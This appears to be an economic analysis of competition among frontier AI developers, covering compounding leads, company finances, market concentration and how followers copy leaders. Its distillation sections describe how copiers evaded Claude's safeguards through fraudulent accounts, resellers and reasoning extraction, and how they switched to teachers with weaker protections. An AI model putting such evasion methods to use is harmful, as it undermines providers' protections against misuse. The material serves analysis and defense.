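Take a leader and one rival over a single generation of models. Measure the leader's lead in quality in standard deviations of trial scores, and its advantages in revenue and compute in doublings, so that four times the compute counts as two doublings. Each standard deviation of quality brings the leader *b* doublings of relative revenue. Each of those brings *c* doublings of relative compute, and each doubling of relative compute adds *a* standard deviations of quality. Rivals also copy, so only a share ρ of the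 old lead survives into the next generation. Then

next lead = (ρ + a × b × c) × current lead

The lead compounds if the bracket is above 1, persists if it equals 1 and fades if it is lower.

Nobody has measured these numbers well, but the calculations for the best of *n* trials give a value for *a*. The table assumes that half the old lead survives (ρ = 0.5) and that the extra money buys more trials of the same size. The third column also assumes that a lead of one standard deviation doubles relative revenue and that compute grows in proportion to revenue (b = c = 1). The last column drops the assumption about revenue and gives the ratio at which the lead would just persist.

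| Distribution of trial results | Quality per doubling of compute (a) | Lead of 1 after one generation | Revenue ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, rival runs 1,000 trials | 0.19 | 0.69 | 6.4× |
| Normal, rival runs 1 million trials | 0.13 | 0.63 | 14× |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.6× |

With a normal tail, the loop weakens as budgets grow, because each doubling of the budget yields a smaller improvement. To sustain the loop, a leader would then need a very large commercial reward for a modest advantage in quality. With an exponential tail, a 65 percent advantage in revenue is enough to sustain it.

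The formula also shows how large a lead outside money can sustain. Suppose a parent company gives the leader four times its rival's budget in every generation, on top of whatever the loop provides. In the first row, the lead settles at about 1.2 standard deviations and stays there as long as the parent keeps paying.

### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

The loop compares two developers, but the amount they spend also affects how many developers can survive. The economist John Sutton analyzed this problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market.

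Suppose N equal firms compete on quantity in a market with total sales S. A standard result is that each earns S/N² before subtracting F, the fixed, sunk cost of entry. Firms keep entering until S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F). A market with $100 million of sales and an entry cost of $1 million supports 10 firms. If sales quadruple, it supports 20.

Now let firms choose how much to spend on quality, and suppose that raising quality by 1 percent raises the cost by β percent. A larger market makes quality more valuable, so every firm spends more. When profits have fallen to zero and no firm wants to change its spending, the number of firms satisfies

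2(N − 1)² ÷ N = β

Market size does not appear in the formula. If β is 4, N is 3.7, so the market can support three firms. If sales quadruple, each firm spends four times as much on quality, and the market still cannot support a fourth.

Spending on model search fits this description because developers choose how much to spend, cannot get the money back, and have reason to spend more when they have more customers. If the results of search have a thin tail, quality soon becomes expensive to improve, so β is large and the market can support more developers than it could with a heavy tail. The formula assumes that all customers rank the products in the same order and that firms cannot copy one another. Relaxing either assumption lets the market support more firms. The formula also doesn't determine which firm leads, so the lead could pass back and forth among the same few firms.

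### When the leader tries harder

Whether the leader stays ahead depends on how much each firm gains by investing. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) modeled two firms whose profits depend on the gap between them, and found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits.

For example, suppose the leader is one step ahead. If it moves two steps ahead, it will earn 12 and the follower 1. If the follower catches up, each will earn 4. The leader has 8 at stake and the follower 3, so the leader tries harder. Now suppose the leader would earn 9 and the follower 1 if the leader moved two steps ahead, and each would earn 6 if the follower caught up. The follower now has 5 at stake and the leader 3, so the gap tends to close.

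Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, extended the analysis to more than two firms. A firm's profit is its number of customers multiplied by its margin per customer. An improvement that lets a firm charge $1 more is worth $100 to a firm with 100 customers and $10 to a firm with 10. A rival's improvement reduces a firm's customers and margins, which makes further investment less attractive to that firm. If these effects hold, and investing is not much more expensive for leaders, a leader invests at least as much as any follower.

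Investing more does not guarantee a growing market share. For that, Athey and Schmutzler add the condition that total demand must not grow when all firms improve equally. AI models fail this condition, since better models from every developer have brought in new customers. They also list several forces that help followers:

- A leader may run out of improvements to find, as developers seem to do when they tune hyperparameters.
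- The cost of an advance may depend on the level a firm wants to reach and not on where it starts. If reaching level *y* costs *y*², moving up one level costs a firm at level 4 25 units and a firm at level 2 only 9. A developer that trains each model from scratch is in roughly this position, although what it learned from earlier trials lowers its costs.
- Followers benefit from trying something different. Athey and Schmutzler cite Cabral (1999), who argued that a leader prefers research whose results will resemble its rivals', because if everyone succeeds or fails together it stays ahead. A follower prefers independent projects that might let it leap past.

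If patient firms fix their plans in advance, leaders still invest more. Athey and Schmutzler consider such commitment plausible when research needs large capital expenditures. If patient firms can adjust their plans every period, leaders may no longer invest more. Developers that sign compute contracts lasting up to 20 years are closer to fixing their plans in advance. History includes examples of both outcomes, and Athey and Schmutzler mention mainframe computers and aircraft as industries where followers made large investments and took the lead.

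### The theory applied to AI models

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of AI models into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. The fixed costs favor firms with many customers, and a developer can use one pretrained model for copyediting, programming and health advice. They expect these economies of scale and scope to push the market toward concentration.

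Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. The top-ranked model would be expected to win only 57.7 percent of comparisons with the fourth-best, so they were close substitutes. xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders.

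OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Competition like this makes it harder for a developer to turn a better model into money for the next search. A small lead in quality earns little extra if customers can get a nearly equal model elsewhere, and low prices leave little profit to spend on searching. Developers then depend on investors or other businesses for the money.

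### Growth at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has since grown much faster than the market as a whole. Its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

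Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew 46 percent between the second and third. This growth is what the loop predicts for a developer whose models are improving. Customers also seem to respond quickly to changes in relative quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third-quarter growth largely to a weak period for Anthropic's models while OpenAI released a strong model, though some observers blame the summer season.

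The same figures are evidence against a compounding lead for OpenAI. OpenAI had the better-known product, more revenue and more compute, but Anthropic still grew faster. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its computing infrastructure gave it a structural lead over Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). By August, Anthropic's reported revenue was higher than OpenAI's. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year from its 2025 level and OpenAI's kept growing threefold, Anthropic would catch up in about three years.

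How Anthropic's revenue compares with OpenAI's depends on how each company counts sales of its models through cloud companies. Anthropic counts all of this revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20 percent before 2026, according to Epoch AI. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue included such sales in full, and that OpenAI's own figure was $20 billion lower. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis, so the two companies were roughly level when such sales are counted in full.

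OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from smaller rivals. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as those two companies do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The loop may be helping the top two stay ahead of everyone else, even though it has not kept OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. But investors have also given the top two far more capital, so revenue alone does not explain the gap.

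Growth at this speed cannot continue for long. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic used roughly 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's total 2.5-fold, the two companies would need nearly all of the world's AI compute by the end of 2029. OpenAI's plans already imply slower growth. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2027, one reading of OpenAI's forecast, would mean 2.5-fold growth a year.

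### Who pays for the compute

A developer can pay for compute with revenue from its AI models, money from investors or money from its other businesses, but only revenue from AI models completes the money loop. The table compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on compute and infrastructure. The 2025 revenue figure is a projection from near the end of that year, cited by Epoch AI. The first-quarter 2026 figures are first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, with revenue from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*.

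| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered two thirds of its compute costs and less than half of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Investors paid the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its large reported losses came mostly from an accounting rule that counts it as a loss when the company's notes become more valuable, as they did when its share price rose.

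Anthropic's revenue therefore began to pay for its compute only in 2026. The loop cannot explain much of the growth before then, except through investors' expectations of later revenue. The loop also became more expensive to run in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue on compute, partly because it had bought short-term capacity at high prices.

Anthropic is still raising outside money. It planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. The sale would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*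 (2026). That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing.

Lenders have been willing to lend against that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Of that protected debt, $24 billion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5 percent, a difference of $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected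 lenders are also repaid first.

Borrowing can strengthen or weaken the loop. If lenders prefer the current leader, it can borrow against next year's revenue and spend the money now, which raises *c*. If they are equally willing to finance a promising follower, the follower can pay for its search before it has earned the revenue. Anthropic got its loans while it was still the smaller of the two, so borrowing helped the follower in that case.

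Google and Meta pay for AI with revenue from advertising and other businesses, so their budgets depend much less on how good their models are. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the cloud and internet giants' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. The Next Web reported that month that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in. They can cover the difference for years from savings and debt, but further increases will have to compete with dividends and share buybacks, and will be limited by what shareholders accept.

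OpenAI has met limits on both revenue and investment. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about a year of revenue at the November rate. Axios reported that investors had already become less interested in OpenAI's shares in the spring because of its heavy spending on compute. The two flat months may be a pause, but if revenue stays flat, OpenAI will need outside funding to keep tripling its compute.

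### Why owners rent compute to rivals

Anthropic gets most of its compute from competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing capacity, own stakes in it, buy its models and offer models of their own. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini.

Renting chips to a rival can make sense because extra trials are worth less to a developer that already runs many. If results are normally distributed, one more trial raises the expected best score about 12 times as much for a developer with 1,000 trials as for one with 10,000. The smaller developer may therefore pay more for a chip-hour than the owner could gain by using it. Idle chips also earn their owner nothing. SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October 2026, and Parekh credits its AI business.

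The owner loses something when a rival's model improves. But if it refuses to rent computing capacity to the rival, the rival can usually rent from someone else, and the owner loses the rent as well. Investing in the rival reduces the loss further. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that when Anthropic committed $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and kept the option to add $20 billion. Amazon therefore earns money whether customers choose its own models or Claude. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and a large outside customer spreads the design cost over more units.

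Rental markets weaken the loop for the companies that own the chips, since a follower with money can buy the same input. But renting also makes the follower dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own compute needs first and might learn about its business from what it buys. It has begun leasing data centers through partners that do not compete with it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

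### Measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of AI production. The table combines those figures with rough calculations based on estimates of compute, revenue and chip supply.

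| What is measured | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Compute used by the five largest developers, end of 2025 | about 2,200 | 4.5 |
| AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms | above 4,000 | fewer than 2.5 |
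| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The figures for models disagree because they count different things. A count of releases gives a small free model the same weight as the best model in ChatGPT. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, attracts people who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out direct use of ChatGPT and Claude. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 percent of its activity in July 2026, even though the leading Chinese firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese firms charge less, and other companies can run their open-weight models without paying them.

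The compute and revenue figures come closer to measuring who can pay for a large search, but both overstate concentration because the compute row covers only the top five developers and the revenue row leaves out Google, among others. The true values probably lie between the usage figure and these two.

Estimates of market share in chips also depend on how the market is defined. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics processors in early 2024, while Akimitsu puts one company's share of all AI accelerators at 86 percent. The second category is wider because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

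Akimitsu's main finding is that the supply chain becomes more concentrated the further back it is traced from models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. All developers depend on these suppliers, which limit how quickly the industry can turn revenue into compute. When suppliers cannot expand fast enough, a developer that earns more can still outbid its rivals, but part of the extra money pays for higher prices instead of more trials.

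## How followers copy what search has found

A rival that learns the winning configuration from a developer's 1,000 trials only has to train it once. This saves a larger share of compute when the developer used more of its compute for search. The imaginary developer's trials took 56 percent as much compute as its pretraining run, so a rival with the full recipe could save about 36 percent of the developer's total compute. If a leader divides its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, and nearly everything outside its final runs is search, the rival could save up to 90 percent.

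A follower still has to test what it copies, because its chips, software and data differ from the leader's. Hugging Face started from published designs and still used 37 percent of its compute on experiments, a restart and debugging. How much a follower saves by copying also depends on how it learns what the leader found. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumors, training on a frontier model's outputs, studying a model's behavior to work out how its developer built it, and learning only that something is possible. Followers can also download models and hire the leader's staff.

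### Papers and open weights

A paper describes a method and often reports a large test of it. The test can be more useful to a follower than the idea. Mixture of experts, for example, may not help until a model is large, so a developer that can run only small trials might reject it. A rival's paper that reports success at full scale prevents that mistake. Papers reach everyone at once, but the developer that found the method decides when to publish and may wait until the method no longer gives it an advantage.

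Papers usually leave out most of the failed trials, so followers may repeat them. Published gains are partly luck, and some shrink when another team tests them. Followers also copy mistakes, as they did with Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule after 2020.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters, so followers get the result of the search on the day of release. The files also show the architecture, which allowed the developers of Kimi K2 to start from DeepSeek-V3's design. The files do not include the data mixture, the learning rate or the failed trials, so a follower can use and adapt the model more easily than it can build a successor.

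The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they cost little, are easy to customize and perform close to the frontier. These businesses get a good model without a search budget of their own.

### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change jobs know things that aren't in papers or model parameters, including which trials failed. To get this knowledge, the new employer pays a salary and waits out a notice period. The old employer loses a worker but keeps its code, records and remaining staff, so both employers end up with much of the knowledge.

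In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves from AI-related jobs at one firm to jobs at another in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most received 55.8 percent of these workers in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022.

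Li and colleagues also estimated how a firm's new hires grow with its accumulated hires, treating new hires as proportional to accumulated hires raised to a power α. If α is above 1, larger firms pull further ahead. In the United States α was 1.046 for AI hiring, so a firm with ten times the accumulated AI hires of another attracted about 11 times as many new ones. In Southeast Asia, where α was 1.239, it attracted about 17 times as many. For other kinds of work α was slightly below 1 in all three markets. The AI hiring pattern looks like a lead that compounds, but Li and colleagues note that some firms may have been more attractive employers all along.

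The firms at the center of the network of moves between AI jobs changed often. Of the US firms in the most central tenth one year, 72.6 percent were still there the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other jobs. Some of this turnover may be noise, because with fewer moves between AI jobs, a few hires can change a firm's rank.

Knowledge can spread between firms even when hiring is concentrated in a few of them. The best-connected US firm in 2022 exchanged AI workers with 711 of the other 2,254 firms, so it and many other companies had a chance to learn from each other. Firms that moved one standard deviation closer to the center of this hiring network were worth about 2.3 percent more the following year, after accounting for the number of AI workers they employed. That fits the idea that firms learn from the people they hire, though investors may also have liked the same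 firms that job seekers did.

The study provides little evidence about today's model developers, because its data end in 2022 and its AI workers include staff at banks, retailers and carmakers. It also covers only moves between firms based in the same market, so it misses researchers who leave American laboratories for Chinese ones. Up to 2022, at least, hiring seems to have helped the largest employers gather knowledge faster than departures spread it.

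### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. A developer doing this sends the model many prompts on the skills it wants, such as programming, and trains on the replies. It may also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer.

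In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its reply. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic gave much larger counts in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

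| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
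| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

In two weeks in July, DeepSeek produced about 80 times as many exchanges as its February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Exchanges also differ in value. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers mostly went through resellers that run networks of false accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers, and kept the replies as training data.

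Anthropic sells the model in question and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in these claims. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support its main accusation in a joint advisory that names six firms and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful, because its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1.

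Distillation is fast. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a White House official accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so if the accusation is right, the copying took about six weeks at most.

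Copying is also cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges returned 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the replies would cost $650,000, excluding charges for the prompts. That is less than half a percent of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute. With ten times as many tokens per exchange, the replies would still cost less than 5 percent of it. Paying specialists $85 an hour to write 13 million examples, at two hours each, would cost $2.2 billion.

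The real price may be even lower. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market in which Chinese customers can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers fund the discount partly by exploiting free credits, splitting subscriptions among several users and selling records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

In this example, MiniMax collects 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as Beam processed in pretraining. At that scale, distillation mainly replaces expert-written examples and trial and error in post-training. The follower still has to pretrain its own model or start from an open-weight one.

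### What a distilled model gains and lacks

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improves programming, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. Because better reasoning helps with almost every task, the student model also improved in areas that barely appeared in the exchanges, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. The teacher model's safeguards against misuse did not carry over.

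Distillation does not always work so well. Earlier researchers had found that a small student can learn less from a teacher far above its level than from one closer to it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested this with two families of open models and found that the benefits of a stronger teacher often outweigh the mismatch. Much of the benefit comes from the additional training data a stronger teacher supplies. But many earlier evaluations had not compared the student with itself before distillation, so some reported successes may not have been improvements. If stronger teachers are usually better, a leader's improvements also improve the material its followers can copy.

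Some of a leader's training data can also leak to followers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher model can reproduce its training examples, any student model trained on its outputs is exposed to them. A follower might then get some of the examples that the leader paid specialists to write.

The student does not learn the teacher's architecture, data mixture or hyperparameters, so its developer must still search for the settings of its next large model. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals but sell for less. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only about half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on Induction Labs' machine-learning tasks, but the two models differ in much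 more than how they were copied or trained. A cheaper, slightly worse model can still take customers from the leader, reducing the revenue that funds the leader's next search.

The size of these gains in Chinese models remains uncertain because the disclosures report the number of exchanges, not how much the models improved. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the accused developers could do that.

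### Knowing that something is possible

A follower can learn something even when the leader reveals no method. Suppose exactly one of ten equally expensive approaches to a problem works. A developer that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. A rival that learns which one works needs one attempt. A rival that learns only that one of the ten works still needs 5.5 on average, but it knows not to give up.

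Knowing that another company has succeeded can change which projects are worth starting. A project that costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of earning $50 million loses $5 million on average. Another company's success might raise that chance to 50 percent, and the project would then gain $15 million on average. The news is free and spreads on the day of the announcement, but the follower still pays for its own failed trials.

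This channel is hard to separate from the others. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and about four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model. The news that the approach worked and DeepSeek's own research may have been enough, but the three agencies say DeepSeek also distilled American models.

### Do followers spend more on final runs?

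If followers skip failed trials, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax also ran the largest of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure. They give little weight to a report that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

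The dates weaken the link between distillation and these shares. MiniMax's figures cover spending up to September 2025, but the agencies date its distillation to late 2025. Z.ai's figures end in June 2025, a year before the campaign that Anthropic reported. If copying changes how companies spend, the effect should be clearer in their 2026 accounts.

The prediction also depends on a follower using its savings to train larger models. The follower could instead keep searching from a better starting point. In the earlier calculation of when to stop searching, the best number of trials depended on the value of an improvement and the cost of a trial, not on the quality of the baseline. A follower that copied a better baseline for free would therefore run as many trials as before and end up with a better model. Its share of spending on final runs would not change, so Z.ai's low share is weak evidence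 against copying, and MiniMax's high share is weak evidence for it, especially since much of that share came from video models.

A better test would compare how much research compute each company used to reach the same quality. Even then, some of the follower's saving would come from cheaper chips and from better methods that let each trial use less compute.

### How leaders defend their lead

Whether a lead lasts depends partly on the share of it that survives copying, called ρ in the calculation of the money loop. Under the assumptions of that calculation, if trial results have a normal tail and the rival runs 1,000 trials, the lead does not shrink if 81 percent of it survives each generation. With an exponential tail, 31 percent is enough.

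Developers can keep findings out of papers more easily than they can stop employees from talking or leaving. They often keep their data methods secret, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment that might have helped its rivals. No one seems to have measured how long such secrets last or how much they slow a follower.

Keeping a model unreleased prevents outsiders from distilling it, but also prevents the developer from selling it. Uren argues similarly that the US export controls that briefly applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models. A leader can also release new models faster. Followers would still need as long to copy each one, but the leader would make more progress in that time. MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that followers would start copying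 each new model at once. The benefits of withholding models and of releasing them faster are also unmeasured.

Terms of use have not stopped determined copiers. Anthropic prohibits this kind of distillation and blocks access from China, but when it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second. Uren reports that intermediaries travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass identity checks in person.

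To defend against distillation, Anthropic gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, limits changes to earlier parts of a conversation, and uses classifiers to detect suspicious traffic. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports early evidence that these defenses reduce the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. That figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

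The effect on rival models is probably smaller than the effect on the data they collect. Anthropic found that significant gains required fewer exchanges than these developers had gathered. If each doubling of the data adds about the same improvement, a 90 percent cut in the data removes the benefit of only the last 3.3 doublings. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and developers can still buy transcripts from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers that route harder to stop than direct attacks.

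Followers can also switch to a different teacher model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. One company's defenses may protect its lead over other leading developers but do little to slow followers, because they need only one good teacher.

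Outsiders cannot easily compare companies' defenses. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that researchers test defenses under different assumptions about how many queries an attacker can make, how much data it can collect and what the service lets it do. A defense that works against a small attacker may fail against one with 5,000 accounts, the number Alibaba used in a single pool.

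### Government responses

The US government has so far done more to help companies defend themselves than to punish copying. In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess these campaigns, list the responsible organizations and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation a day later. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill, proposed in October, would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance for companies (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

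The security agencies' September advisory recommends that developers share information about attacks and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Altered replies would make the copied data less useful, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers.

Trade penalties might deter companies more, but they affect the wider relationship with China. Uren cites a Reuters report that in June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any company over distillation. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict its models.

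Both Anthropic and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, connect distillation to the supply of advanced chips. A developer with copied data still needs chips to train on it, so export controls limit how much of the data it can use. The controls have less effect on a follower that already has enough chips for post-training and can download an open-weight model to start from.

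## What a larger budget does to the capability gap over time

A leader can turn a better model into revenue and faster research, while followers can copy what the leader finds. The best evidence of which effect is stronger comes from measuring how much better the leaders' models are and whether the difference has grown.

### Compute and the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied why some models score higher than others. They collected 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They fitted this formula to the data:

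log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which keeps rising as the score approaches 100 percent. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better for the compute they use. The remainder is specific to each model.

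Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent or from 80 to 90 percent. The same slope converts every other effect into the extra compute that would have raised the score as much.

| Source of difference | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| Actual growth in compute, from the top model of 2022–23 to the top model of 2024–25 | about 5,000 |
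| Shared progress over the same period | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 2.3 |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 60.5 |
| Models of the same developer, 90th percentile compared with 10th | 41 |

Over the period, the top score rose from 30.2 percent, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

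Methods matter more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute of the smallest model scoring at least 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. With small developers included, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold. A developer therefore needs good methods to match an old score, and also a great deal of compute to set a record.

### How far to trust these figures

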